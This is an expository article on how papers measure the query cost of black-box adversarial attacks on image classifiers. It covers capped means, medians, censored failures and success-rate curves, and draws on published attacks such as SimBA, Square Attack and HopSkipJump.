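# Comparing adversarial attacks on the images that are hardest to attack

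## Attacks that query an image classifier, and how their cost is counted

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, usually by scoring every possible label and picking the one with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and changes too small for a person to notice can make them pick the wrong label. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but returns "bus" after a slight shift in the pixel values. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the procedure for finding it an attack.

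An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier has to work by trial and error, sending in an altered picture, reading the answer and altering the picture again. Each input and the answer returned count as one query. Some pictures take a few dozen queries and others take thousands, so two attacks with almost the same average can still differ greatly on the hardest few per cent of images. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran the long-established Square Attack and their own attack, RIBA, against the Inception-v3 classifier. Square Attack averaged 221 queries and RIBA 239, but on the 5% of images hardest to attack, Square Attack averaged 2,779 and RIBA 2,069.

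### Distortion and the attacker's goal

To a classifier, a picture is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which most papers scale to lie between 0 and 1. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, set out the usual definition. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that the classifier gives to label $k$ for picture $x$, and let $y$ be the correct label. A picture $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

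$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d .$$

The three conditions are that the top label is wrong, the change is no larger than $\epsilon$, and the result is still a valid picture. The second is the distortion limit. The changes it allows depend on the norm, which is the rule for turning a change spread over many thousands of values into a single number. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of values changed.

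A common $\ell_\infty$ limit on CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32 images in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, papers often use 0.05. Andriushchenko's group also ran ImageNet tests with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, which is a very different constraint. Inception-v3 takes 299-by-299 images, so changing all 268,203 values by 0.05 produces an $\ell_2$ distortion of about 26. An image can therefore be called hard to attack only for a stated norm and limit.

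The definition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which usually takes many more queries. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) measured a median of 944 queries for the untargeted version of their attack and 7,038 for the targeted version.

### What the attacker sees

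An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which change to the image will most reduce the correct label's score. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attacks by how much of the output the attacker sees. Score-based attacks use the scores or probabilities for the labels, while decision-based attacks, also called hard-label attacks, use only the predicted label.

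This difference greatly affects how many queries an attack needs. If the probability of "tiger cat" falls from 0.80 to 0.79, a score-based attacker knows that the last change helped. A decision-based attacker sees "tiger cat" both times and learns almost nothing. Real services often fall between the two. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out that many commercial interfaces return scores for only the few most likely labels. They found only one attack designed for that setting.

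In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a different model and hopes that it works on the target. A pure transfer attack makes no exploratory queries to the target, so it counts as using no queries here.

Queries are worth counting because operators usually limit them or charge for them. Chen and his co-authors noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and that an operator might treat a burst of near-identical pictures as fraud. When Guo and colleagues tested the same service, it charged $1.50 per thousand images, and they estimated that some rival attacks would cost up to $150 per picture. Suya and colleagues mention one exception, a model that runs encrypted on the attacker's own hardware, which the attacker can query indefinitely.

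### One attack, step by step

SimBA, which Guo's group proposed, is one of the simplest score-based attacks. It uses random search, trying one random change at a time and keeping it if it helps. The steps for an untargeted attack are as follows.

1. Query the original picture and note the probability of the correct label.
2. Pick at random a direction that has not come up before. In the plainest version, a direction is one colour value of one pixel.
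3. Add a fixed step to that value and query the result. If the probability of the correct label fell, keep the change.
4. If it did not fall, subtract the step instead and query again. Keep that change if it helps, and otherwise drop the direction for good.
5. Stop as soon as some other label has the highest probability. Otherwise go back to step 2.

An attack's query cost for an image is the number of queries it makes up to and including the first success. In this example with invented numbers, query 1 returns 0.800 for "tiger cat". Query 2 adds to one pixel and returns 0.801, which is worse for the attack, so query 3 subtracts from that pixel instead. This returns 0.799, and the attack keeps the change. Query 4 adds to a second pixel and returns 0.796, so the attack keeps that change too. Queries 5 and 6 try a third pixel in both directions and return 0.797 and 0.798, so the attack leaves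 that pixel unchanged. It has now used six queries to make two useful changes. If the label first flips on query 612, the query cost is 612.

Guo and colleagues found that an update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first try is often right. In their test on ResNet-50, a standard network, adding or subtracting the direction lowered the correct label's probability for 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of directions made of smooth, low-frequency waves across the whole picture. SimBA-DCT, the version of SimBA that uses these waves, took a median of 582 queries in untargeted attacks, and only 36 on one picture. In the targeted test, it had still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries.

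Square Attack also keeps a change only if it helps, a rule that *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes as hill-climbing, but its changes are much larger. Its $\ell_\infty$ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers pixel values by the full distortion limit. It then recolours one randomly placed square at a time, shrinking the squares on a fixed schedule, and keeps a square if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. On one ImageNet network, VGG-16-BN, the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images, so the median number of queries was one.

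(A median of 1 also leaves no room for a query on the original picture, which the count for SimBA above includes. Nobody will care about that one query on an image that costs 3,000.)

Other differences in counting are larger. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on a search method for problems with very many variables, counts every pass of a candidate picture through the classifier as one query. Iterations and batches are different units. One iteration of SimBA can take two queries, and a batch contains many pictures. Krone and colleagues report that RIBA needs 107 queries on average against a CIFAR-10 classifier if it sends pictures one by one, and 13 calls if it sends 64 at a time. Those 13 calls amount to 832 queries, so batching reduces the number of calls but increases the number of queries nearly eightfold.

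The number of queries an attack needs also depends on chance. A second run of a random search on the same image tries different changes and generally succeeds after a different number of queries, which is why *GRAPE* averages its reported counts over ten runs. Every experiment also sets a query budget, the largest number of queries the attack may make on one image. If the attack reaches the budget without succeeding, we know only that it needed more queries than the budget allowed. In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), plain untargeted SimBA with a budget of 10,000 queries succeeded on only 43 of 100 images against ResNet-50, so the exact counts for the other 57 are unknown.

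### Two kinds of experiment

The tests of Square Attack and RIBA fix the distortion limit in advance and count queries until the attack succeeds. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the task as finding an adversarial example within a given distortion limit, using at most $n$ queries, for an image that the classifier gets right. Square Attack stays at or close to the limit throughout, so the final distortion doesn't show how hard the image was to attack. The query count is the measure of difficulty, and an image is hard if the attack needs many queries or runs out of them.

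The other kind of experiment fixes the number of queries and measures how much distortion remains. It developed alongside decision-based attacks, which have no score to improve and so usually start from a heavily distorted image that is already misclassified, then reduce the distortion. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from random noise that the classifier labels differently from the original image. At each step it moves a little sideways at random, then a little towards the original, and keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, speeds this up. It queries many small random changes to a point on the border between right and wrong labels, uses the resulting labels to estimate which way the border faces, takes a step, and returns to the border by binary search.

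These attacks start from an image that is already misclassified, so their success rate is 100% from the start and can't be used to compare them. Brendel's group instead scored attacks by the median squared $\ell_2$ distance between the original and adversarial images, and *Back in Black* (2021) describes comparisons of HopSkipJump with older attacks at an equal number of queries. Here, an image is hard if its distortion is still high when the queries run out.

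These two meanings of "hard" are related, but they treat borderline cases differently. In the first experiment, a picture whose nearest adversarial example lies just outside the distortion limit counts as a failure at any query budget, just like a picture whose nearest adversarial example is ten times as far away. In the second, it ends with slightly more distortion than pictures of similar difficulty. However, the second experiment does not measure how many queries an attacker would need to get a usable picture, which is what someone paying per query wants to know.

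An experimenter can also run the first experiment with a decision-based attack, by setting a distortion limit and counting queries until the attack's shrinking distortion drops below it. This gives a query count for each image, as with SimBA. *GuidedRay* (2026) sets up its label-only attack this way, with both a distortion limit and a query budget. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering 29 query-based attacks, however, defines the first experiment's mathematical problem for score-based attacks and the second's for decision-based ones.

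SimBA, as its inventors tested it, fits neither category neatly. Each accepted change adds to the distortion. Because the directions are orthogonal, the $\ell_2$ distortion after $T$ accepted steps of size 0.2 is $0.2\sqrt{T}$, so 400 accepted steps give a distortion of 4. Queries and distortion grow together, and Guo's group reported both. They also warned that an attack can look more efficient than it is if it fails more often or distorts more. When Andriushchenko and colleagues held SimBA-DCT to an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, which allows 625 steps of that size, it failed on 12.7% of images against ResNet-50. In Guo's own test against a ResNet-50, it had failed on 2.2%. The limit is the obvious explanation for the gap, but it may not account for all of it, because the two tests used different samples and Guo's budget was 10,000 iterations rather than 10,000 queries.

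### What papers report

Most papers with a fixed distortion limit summarize their results with the same few numbers. Zheng and colleagues report the attack success rate and the average and median number of queries. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within the query budget and the distortion limit. A budget of 10,000 queries per image is common but far from universal. *GRAPE*, for example, uses 2,000 and 4,000.

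The averages of two papers may still not be comparable, because papers count failed attacks differently. Krone's and Andriushchenko's groups average over successful attacks only, which makes an attack look better if it fails on the images that need the most queries. *GRAPE* counts each failure as if it had used the full query budget, as does *STROKE* (2026), a paper on attacks that cover small parts of a picture. An average over all images that counts failures this way is called a capped mean.

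Before attacking a classifier, experimenters remove the images that it already gets wrong. An attack on such an image would "succeed" without doing anything, and Guo's group say that they remove these images to avoid inflating the success rate. This excludes few images when the classifier is accurate. Krone's CIFAR-10 network was right on 94.98% of the test set, which left 9,498 images out of 10,000. On ImageNet, their Inception-v3 was right 77.3% of the time and their other network, ViT-B/16, 81.1%, so roughly a fifth of the images were excluded. The excluded images depend on the classifier, so the images that turn out hardest to attack are always the hardest among those that one particular classifier gets right.

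## What average and median query counts leave out

A failed attack gives only a lower bound on the number of queries an image requires. An attack that failed after 10,000 queries might have succeeded on query 10,001, or the image might have no adversarial example within the distortion limit. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Summaries in papers differ mainly in how they treat these failures.

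### Three summaries of the same results

Suppose that an attack tries $N$ images with a query budget of $Q$ and breaks $k$ of them. Let $S$ be the set of broken images and $c_i$ the query cost of image $i$. Then

$$m=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}c_i,\qquad C=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}c_i+(N-k)\,Q\Big),$$

where $m$ is the mean over successes and $C$ is the capped mean. The median over successes is the middle one of the $k$ known costs when they stand in order of size, or the point halfway between the two middle ones if $k$ is even.

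Writing $s=k/N$ for the attack success rate gives a shorter form of the capped mean:

$$C=s\,m+(1-s)\,Q.$$

A reader can therefore calculate the capped mean for any paper that reports the query budget $Q$, the success rate and the mean query count over successes. The capped mean is the average number of queries an attacker makes per image when every failed attempt uses the whole budget. It is also a lower bound on the average number of queries needed to succeed on every image in the test set, because each failed image would have needed more than $Q$.

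An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. Two attacks try the same 100 images, using up to 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 95 images with 100 queries each and fails on the other 5. Attack B succeeds on the same 95 with 200 queries each and on the other 5 with 6,000 each.

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95% | 100% |
| Mean over successes | 100 | 490 |
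| Median over successes | 100 | 200 |
| Capped mean | 595 | 490 |

Attack B makes 19,000 queries on the 95 easy images and 30,000 on the 5 hard ones, or 49,000 in all. Attack A makes 9,500 queries on the easy images and 50,000 on the hard ones, but the mean over successes leaves out those 50,000 because A fails on every hard image. B therefore appears to need almost five times as many queries as A, although it needs only twice as many on the easy images and is the only one to break the hard ones. If B gave up at 5,000 queries per image, it would fail on the hard images too, but its mean over successes would improve from 490 to 200.

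The median over successes avoids that absurd result only because the hard images barely affect it. Attack B's median would still be 200 if the last five images had taken 300 queries each, or 9,000.

### A long tail in real query costs

Real query counts are very uneven, though they do not fall into two neat groups. In *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, a 2018 poster, Suya, Evans and Tian attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images of cats, trying to make a classifier label each one "ship" with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3. They used two score-based attacks, ZOO and a later version, AutoZOOM. ZOO averaged 32,590 queries and AutoZOOM 4,263. For both attacks, the median was below the average, and a small share of the images accounted for much of the average. Suya, Evans and Tian argue that an attacker who can choose among images should skip those that need many queries.

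The two averages are not quite comparable because the attacks had different query limits. Both could run for up to 5,000 iterations, but one iteration uses 256 queries in ZOO and 2 in AutoZOOM. ZOO could therefore use up to 1.28 million queries on one image, and it succeeded on all 500 images. AutoZOOM had to stop at 10,000 queries. When Suya and colleagues sorted the images by the number of queries used, AutoZOOM reached that limit at about the 320th image, so it failed on roughly 180. Its average of 4,263 queries counts each of those failures as 10,000.

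Those 180 failures account for 1.8 million of AutoZOOM's 2.13 million queries, or about 84%. The successful attacks must have averaged only about 1,000 queries. A paper could correctly report the same experiment as either "4,263 queries" or "about 1,000 queries at 64% success". For AutoZOOM, the failures also make up a sizable share of the images, more than a third.

AutoZOOM probably still needs fewer queries than ZOO when the failed images are counted. Those images would have had to take nearly 89,000 queries each, on average, for the two attacks to be equal. But the capped results don't rule that out, and AutoZOOM might have failed on some of those images however many queries it used. The poster also gives detailed results for only one original class and one target class, although it reports similar results for others.

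### When breaking more images raises the average

Attack B's problem in the invented example also appears in published results. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their decision-based attack, DPAttack, with HopSkipJump and several others. DPAttack builds its first distortion from the image's frequency pattern in blocks of pixels, then improves it by flipping the sign of the change in whole regions. One version uses the block size with the best average success rate across budgets, and another picks a block size for each image.

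The results below are for 200 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 classifier, an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 and a budget of 5,000 queries. The last column gives the capped mean, which is not in the paper but is calculated here from the paper's success rates and means.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Median over successes | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce, targeted start | 9.0% | 423 | 128 | 4,588 |
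| Bounce, random start | 9.0% | 525 | 138 | 4,597 |
| HopSkipJump | 10.0% | 884 | 141 | 4,588 |
| DPAttack, block size per image | 63.5% | 953 | 477 | 2,430 |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 67.5% | 1,088 | 572 | 2,359 |
| Tangent | 61.5% | 1,347 | 1,304 | 2,753 |
| SurFree | 52.0% | 1,410 | 1,062 | 3,133 |
| CGBA | 34.0% | 1,590 | 958 | 3,841 |

The three attacks with the lowest means over successes have the three highest capped means. HopSkipJump averages 884 queries over the 20 images it broke, and the fixed-block version of DPAttack averages 1,088 over the 135 it broke. HopSkipJump's median is about a quarter of DPAttack's. But HopSkipJump's mean and median leave out the 180 images it failed to break, on which it spent its full 5,000 queries each, or 900,000 in total. Dividing all the queries by the number of broken images gives about 45,900 queries per success for HopSkipJump and 3,500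 for DPAttack.

The same results make it unlikely that HopSkipJump, like Attack A, is the attack that needs fewer queries on easy images. With a limit of 100 queries per image, the fixed-block version of DPAttack broke 29 images (14.5%), using an average of 39 queries. HopSkipJump broke fewer images with a limit fifty times as high.

Even among HopSkipJump's 20 successes, the average doesn't show that some images needed far more queries than others. The median was 141, so the ten images that needed the fewest queries took at most 1,410 in total. All 20 took about 17,700, so the other ten must have averaged at least 1,600.

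Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for results where DPAttack averages more queries than a rival, although their remarks concern other attacks and $\ell_\infty$ limits. They say that DPAttack sometimes averages more queries than targeted-start Bounce because it breaks "hard" samples, while Bounce fails on them and its average leaves them out. For example, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 300 queries on ResNet-50, Bounce averaged 54 queries at 21.0% success and the fixed-block DPAttack averaged 67 at 83.5%. They say something similar about ADBA, another decision-based attack, at the very small limit of 0.01, where DPAttack's average is slightly higher because it succeeds on "hard samples".

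The arithmetic behind the explanation is sound, but two averages can't prove that it applies in a particular case. An attack that wastes queries on easy images can have the same high mean over its successes. Telling the two causes apart requires comparing both attacks' query counts image by image on the same images. The success rates also call for some caution because they come from DPAttack's inventors, who retuned HopSkipJump's batch size to work with very small budgets. A different setting might have suited HopSkipJump better at 5,000 queries.

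### Counting each failure as the full budget

A capped mean is the obvious way to account for failed attacks. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports averages with and without the cap, so readers can see what difference it makes. The main results average over successful attacks only. The supplement repeats most of them, counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the full budget.

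Their attack, SWITCH, relies on a surrogate, a second model to which the attacker has full access. The attacker calculates the surrogate's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every pixel so as to hurt the correct label most, and tries that direction on the target. If it doesn't help, SWITCH tries the opposite direction and keeps the better of the two. Ma's group compared this with two variations:

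- NO SWITCH always follows the surrogate's gradient, whether or not it helps, and uses one query per step.
- SWITCH-RGF behaves like SWITCH until both directions fail, and then spends a batch of queries, for example 50, on estimating the target's own gradient.

On 1,000 TinyImageNet images, with a DenseNet-121 classifier and an $\ell_2$ limit of 2, the simpler attack, NO SWITCH, broke 25.6% of the images and SWITCH-RGF broke 99.4%. NO SWITCH averaged 399 queries and SWITCH-RGF averaged 1,010, but these averages include only the images each attack broke. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become 7,542 for NO SWITCH and 1,064 for SWITCH-RGF.

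The comparison between NO SWITCH and plain SWITCH shows this even more clearly, because the two differ in a single step. They behave almost identically as long as the surrogate's direction keeps helping. On CIFAR-10 images and the WRN-28 network, adding the switch raised the success rate from 80.5% to 97.3% and lowered the capped mean from 1,982 queries to 407. The mean over successes rose from 39 to 139, which on its own would suggest that the switch more than triples the number of queries the attack needs.

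Averages can be even more misleading when the classifier is defended. Ma's group tested ten attacks on a classifier behind ComDefend, a network that compresses and rebuilds each picture before the classifier sees it. Square Attack averaged 57 queries over its successes, the lowest of the ten, but failed on 63.9% of the images. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives it a capped mean of about 6,400. SWITCH averaged 365 queries over its successes but failed on only 7.5% of the images, so its capped mean is about 1,090.

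For a given mean over successes, a lower success rate can only raise the capped mean or leave it unchanged. In the formula $C=s\,m+(1-s)\,Q$, lowering the success rate moves weight from $m$ to $Q$, and $m$ can't be larger than $Q$ because every success happened within the budget. The supplement's figures for NO SWITCH show this effect, but one of its sentences states that a low success rate, with many images set to 10,000, makes the average low. "Low" appears to be a slip for "high".

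The weakness of the capped mean is that $Q$ is a choice of the experimenter and not a property of either attack. In the invented example, assume that Attack A never breaks its five hard images, however long it runs. Its capped mean is then

$$\frac{95\times 100+5Q}{100}=95+0.05\,Q.$$

Attack B's capped mean is 490 for any budget of at least 6,000 queries, because B has succeeded on every image by then. Attack A has the lower capped mean until the budget reaches $Q=7{,}900$, where the two are equal, and B has the lower one at larger budgets.

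| Query budget | Capped mean of A | Capped mean of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 345 | 440 | A |
| 7,000 | 445 | 490 | A |
| 7,900 | 490 | 490 | equal |
| 10,000 | 595 | 490 | B |
| 20,000 | 1,095 | 490 | B |

At 7,000 queries, A has the better score, even though B already breaks every image and A still fails on five. At 20,000, B looks more than twice as good, although neither attack has changed. Someone could therefore favor A by choosing a budget of 7,000 or B by choosing 20,000, and either budget would look ordinary in a paper.

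Something similar may apply to Ma's results for targeted attacks on the same DenseNet-121. SWITCH broke 74.7% of the images, with an average of 1,241 queries per success. SignHunter, a score-based attack that works out only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, broke 85.3%, with an average of 2,650. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, SWITCH has the lower overall average, at 3,457 against 3,731. SignHunter's is lower once each failure counts as more than roughly 12,600 queries. At 20,000, for example, SignHunter averages about 5,200 and SWITCH about 6,000.

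(A real run with a budget of 20,000 would not give exactly those numbers, because both attacks would have time to break more images. Ma and colleagues do note that SWITCH may level off at a lower success rate when the budget is large, which would help SignHunter.)

The choice of budget affects the capped mean even for attacks that rarely fail. At a budget of 10,000 queries, each percentage point of failures adds 100 queries to the mean. Plain SWITCH failed on 1.4% of the images in the untargeted DenseNet-121 test, and those failures account for 140 of the 311 queries in its capped mean, or almost half. If the budget were 50,000 and the attack still failed on all of those images, they would account for 700 queries.

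A median over all the images is less sensitive to this choice. If an attack breaks more than half of the images, the middle image is one of the successes, and its query count is exact and does not change when the budget goes up. In the same test, SWITCH's median was 54 over successes and 56 over all images. NO SWITCH's went from 35 to 10,000, but the second figure is not a true median. As Ma's group point out, the rule returns 10,000 when the success rate is below 50%, and it means "more than 10,000". The same applies to other positions in the ranking. An attack that breaks 95% of the images gives an exact query count for the image at the 90% mark, whatever the budget, but none for the image at the 97% mark. The success curve, which plots attack success rate against query budget, shows all of these positions at once.

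### Averaging only over images that a rival broke

Another remedy is to compare attacks on the same images, which avoids making up a query count for failures. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) includes a column that averages each attack's queries over the images that NES broke. NES, an early score-based attack that estimates the gradient from many random changes, was the weakest attack in the paper's comparison. This average is nearly the same as one over the images that both attacks broke, except that the stronger attack could in principle fail on an image that NES broke.

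On CIFAR-10, NES broke 29.5% of the images at an average of 2,872 queries. Bandits, a later attack that also estimates the gradient but uses prior knowledge about it to save queries, broke 38.6% at an average of 1,877, about a third fewer. On the images that NES broke, however, Bandits averaged only 520 queries, less than a fifth of what NES needed. The ordinary mean over successes leaves out most of Bandits' advantage because it includes the harder images that only Bandits could break.

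The new column removes that unfairness by excluding the harder images. The remaining numbers let us estimate how many queries Bandits used on them. If Bandits broke every image that NES broke, it must have used about 6,300 queries per image on the 9.1% of the test set that only it broke, twelve times its average of 520 on the shared images. If it missed a few of the images that NES broke, the figure would be somewhat lower. The average of 520 leaves out these harder images, as well as the 61.4% that Bandits did not break.

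*Prior Convictions* (2018), the paper that introduced Bandits, had already used the same restriction. It reports that, with at most 10,000 queries allowed, Bandits was 2.5 times as query-efficient as NES under an $\ell_\infty$ limit and 5 times under an $\ell_2$ limit, counting only the inputs on which NES succeeded. It separately reports that Bandits failed one-sixth as often as NES under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and one-third as often under the $\ell_2$ limit. Reporting both efficiency and failures is much better than reporting the restricted average alone, but neither figure includes the queries Bandits used on the images that only it broke.

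A restricted average also depends on which attacks are compared, because adding a very weak one removes most of the test set. In the ResNet-50 results from Liu's group, the set of images that all eight attacks broke could contain at most 18 of the 200, and those would be easy even for Bounce, the weakest attack. In the invented example, the shared set is the 95 easy images, and the averages are 100 for A and 200 for B. These averages describe the 95 images accurately, but they would be the same if B had also failed on the other five.

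*Prior Convictions* also has a chart that keeps more of this information. It plots the average number of queries per successful image against the number of images broken, so a reader can compare two attacks at an equal number of successes without limiting both to one attack's list. The gap between Bandits and NES appears to widen as successes increase. A similar chart for Attacks A and B would show A at 100 queries and B at 200 when each has broken 95 images. A's line would stop there, and B's would climb to 490 by the hundredth image.

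## Reading success rate against query budget

The success rate, the median and the capped mean each reduce a list of query costs to one number. A graph of attack success rate against query budget keeps the whole list and loses only the information about which cost belongs to which image. For $N$ attacked images with query costs $c_i$, the height of the graph at a budget of $q$ queries is

$$S(q)=\frac{\text{number of images with } c_i\le q}{N}.$$

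This success curve starts at zero, rises by $1/N$ each time another image breaks, and never falls. One run per image is enough to draw it. If experimenters run an attack to 10,000 queries and record the query on which each image broke, they can also count how many images had broken after 100 or 1,000 queries.

Even without a graph, the usual summary numbers give two points on the curve. The final success rate $s$ is its height at the full budget, and its height at the median query count over successes is about $s/2$, because half of the successes have happened by then. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 and up to 60,000 queries per image. Square Attack broke 66.5% of the images with a median of 15,946 queries, and Bandits broke 75.5% with a median of 17,122. Square Attack had therefore broken about 33% of all images by query 15,946,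 and Bandits about 38% by query 17,122. Although Square Attack had the lower median, these numbers give no reason to think that its curve was ever higher.

### The capped mean as an area

Take one image and count the values of $q$, from 0 to $Q-1$, at which it is still unbroken. An image with a query cost of 612 is unbroken at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 611, which makes 612 values. An image that survives the whole budget is unbroken at all $Q$ of them. The count is therefore the image's query cost, with a failure counted as the full budget. Averaging over all images gives

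$$C=\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}\bigl(1-S(q)\bigr).$$

Each term is the gap between the curve and the 100% line, so the capped mean is the area above the curve, up to the budget.

Attacks A and B from the invented example confirm this. A's curve stays at zero for 100 queries, then jumps to 95% and stays there through query 10,000. The area above it is $100 + 0.05\times 9{,}900 = 595$. B's curve jumps to 95% at query 200 and to 100% at query 6,000, so the area above it is $200 + 0.05\times 5{,}800 = 490$.

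The graph also shows why A and B tied at a budget of 7,900 queries. A's curve is 95 points higher for 100 queries, which puts A ahead by 95 queries in the capped mean. The curves then coincide until query 6,000, where B's rises 5 points above A's. Each query added to the budget after that cuts A's lead by 0.05 queries, so the lead disappears after another 1,900 queries, at 7,900.

### Where the hardest 5% appear

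For any one attack, the hardest 5% of images are the last ones to break, together with any that never do. They are the part of the curve above 95%. The capped mean over these images alone is the tail mean, and it comes from the same area, restricted to the top strip of the graph:

$$T=\frac{1}{0.05}\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}\min\bigl(0.05,\;1-S(q)\bigr).$$

With a budget of 10,000, this gives 10,000 for Attack A and 6,000 for Attack B.

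If the curve ends below 95%, the top strip is empty. This happened with all eight attacks that Liu and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, because even the best one succeeded on only 67.5% of the images within 5,000 queries. All eight therefore have a tail mean of 5,000, however much they differ. We can't tell which ten of the 200 images make up the hardest 5% for even the best attack, because it failed on 65 and they all count as 5,000 queries.

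In the test with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, the attacks do succeed on some of the hardest images. The version of DPAttack that picks a block size for each image had a success rate of 92.0% at 500 queries and 97.5% at 1,000, so it began to succeed on its hardest ten images somewhere between those budgets. RayS, an older decision-based attack, went from 89.5% at 1,000 queries to 97.5% at 3,000.

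With 200 images, a success rate of 95% has a sampling error of roughly three points either way. With 2,000 images, the error is about one point. Where a curve is nearly flat, even a small error in success rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of queries. DPAttack gained only 5.5 points between 500 and 1,000 queries, so three points correspond to hundreds of queries.

An attack's published points may also come from separate runs, each with its own curve. In the same $\ell_\infty$ test, HopSkipJump broke 23.0% of the images with a budget of 3,000 queries and 21.0% with 5,000. The success rate can't fall within a single run, because broken images stay broken, so Liu's group probably ran the attack again for each budget.

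Square Attack's schedule for shrinking its squares depends on the query budget. For 10,000 iterations, it halves the area of the squares after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations, and four more times after that. Andriushchenko's group rescale the schedule for other budgets, so a run planned for 1,000 queries switches to small squares much earlier than one planned for 10,000. The curve from the longer run shows how many images the attack had broken by query 1,000, but an attacker limited to 1,000 queries would have used a different schedule and might have done better.

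### How a curve starts and climbs

At small query budgets, the success rate often depends on how many queries an attack needs before it can succeed at all. On ResNet-50 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, DPAttack with a fixed block size broke 37.0% of the images within 10 queries, because its first distortion was often enough. The version that picks the block size first needs about 15 queries to do so. It had broken no images by query 5, but by query 20 it was ahead, with 39.5% against 37.0%. HopSkipJump normally tries 100 random changes at a time, and Liu and colleagues point out that this default gives it a success rate of zero at any budget below 100. Both late starts come from how the attacks work, and the images may be quite easy to attack.

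Further along, the slope is the number of images that break per extra query. A big difference in slope can vanish by the end of the experiment. Against Inception-v3 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, Square Attack's curve was more than ten points above every rival's in the range from 100 to 1,000 queries. At 10,000 queries, Square Attack had failed on 0.3% of the images and SignHunter on 1.0%, so a table of final success rates would show a gap of 0.7 points. (Two rival groups supplied their own results for the graph, on samples of 500 and 10,000 images instead of the usual 1,000, so small gaps from those curves mean little.)

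### Plateaus

In the $\ell_2$ tests by Andriushchenko's group, SimBA's success rate plateaued below 100%, while those of Bandits and Square Attack kept rising. SimBA makes a series of small changes in orthogonal directions, so a later change can't undo a bad early one. Once the total distortion reaches the limit, the attack makes no more progress.

The earlier figures for SimBA suggest roughly when this happens. The 625 steps that fit within an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, at 1.4 to 1.5 queries each, should take about 900 queries. SimBA failed on 12.7% of the images against ResNet-50, and its capped mean at a budget of 10,000 is about 1,780. Roughly 1,160 of that is the area above the flat part of the curve, from query 900 onwards. Most of SimBA's capped mean therefore comes from queries that had no chance of working and that a sensible attacker would not have made.

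A test in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) shows the cause of a plateau even more clearly. The paper's attack, GFCS, uses one or more surrogate models. Like SWITCH, it tries a step along a surrogate's gradient and, if that doesn't help, the opposite step. If every surrogate's gradient fails, GFCS tries random combinations of the directions that change a surrogate's class scores until one works, then goes back to the gradient.

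The experiment used 2,000 ImageNet images per target and up to 10,000 queries per image. With a single surrogate, GFCS succeeded on 99.90% of the images on VGG-16, 99.85% on ResNet-50 and 98.60% on Inception-v3. Without the random combinations, the success rates were 58.55%, 75.90% and 38.25%. This version cannot recover when both steps fail, because the image has not changed and the surrogate will return the same gradient. Its median on VGG-16 was still 6 queries, the same as for the full attack. The two VGG-16 curves match for the easier half of the images and then separate by more than 40 percentage points.

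Adding three more surrogate models, and replacing the first, raised the success rates of the version without random combinations to 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20%. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show that the remaining images are impossible to break. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in which someone who had run only SignHunter might have concluded that a network was nearly unbreakable. The network was trained to resist attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 2.5 and 10,000 queries, SignHunter left 94.9% of the digits correctly classified, while SimBA left 75.8%, Bandits 32.4% and Square Attack 2.4%.

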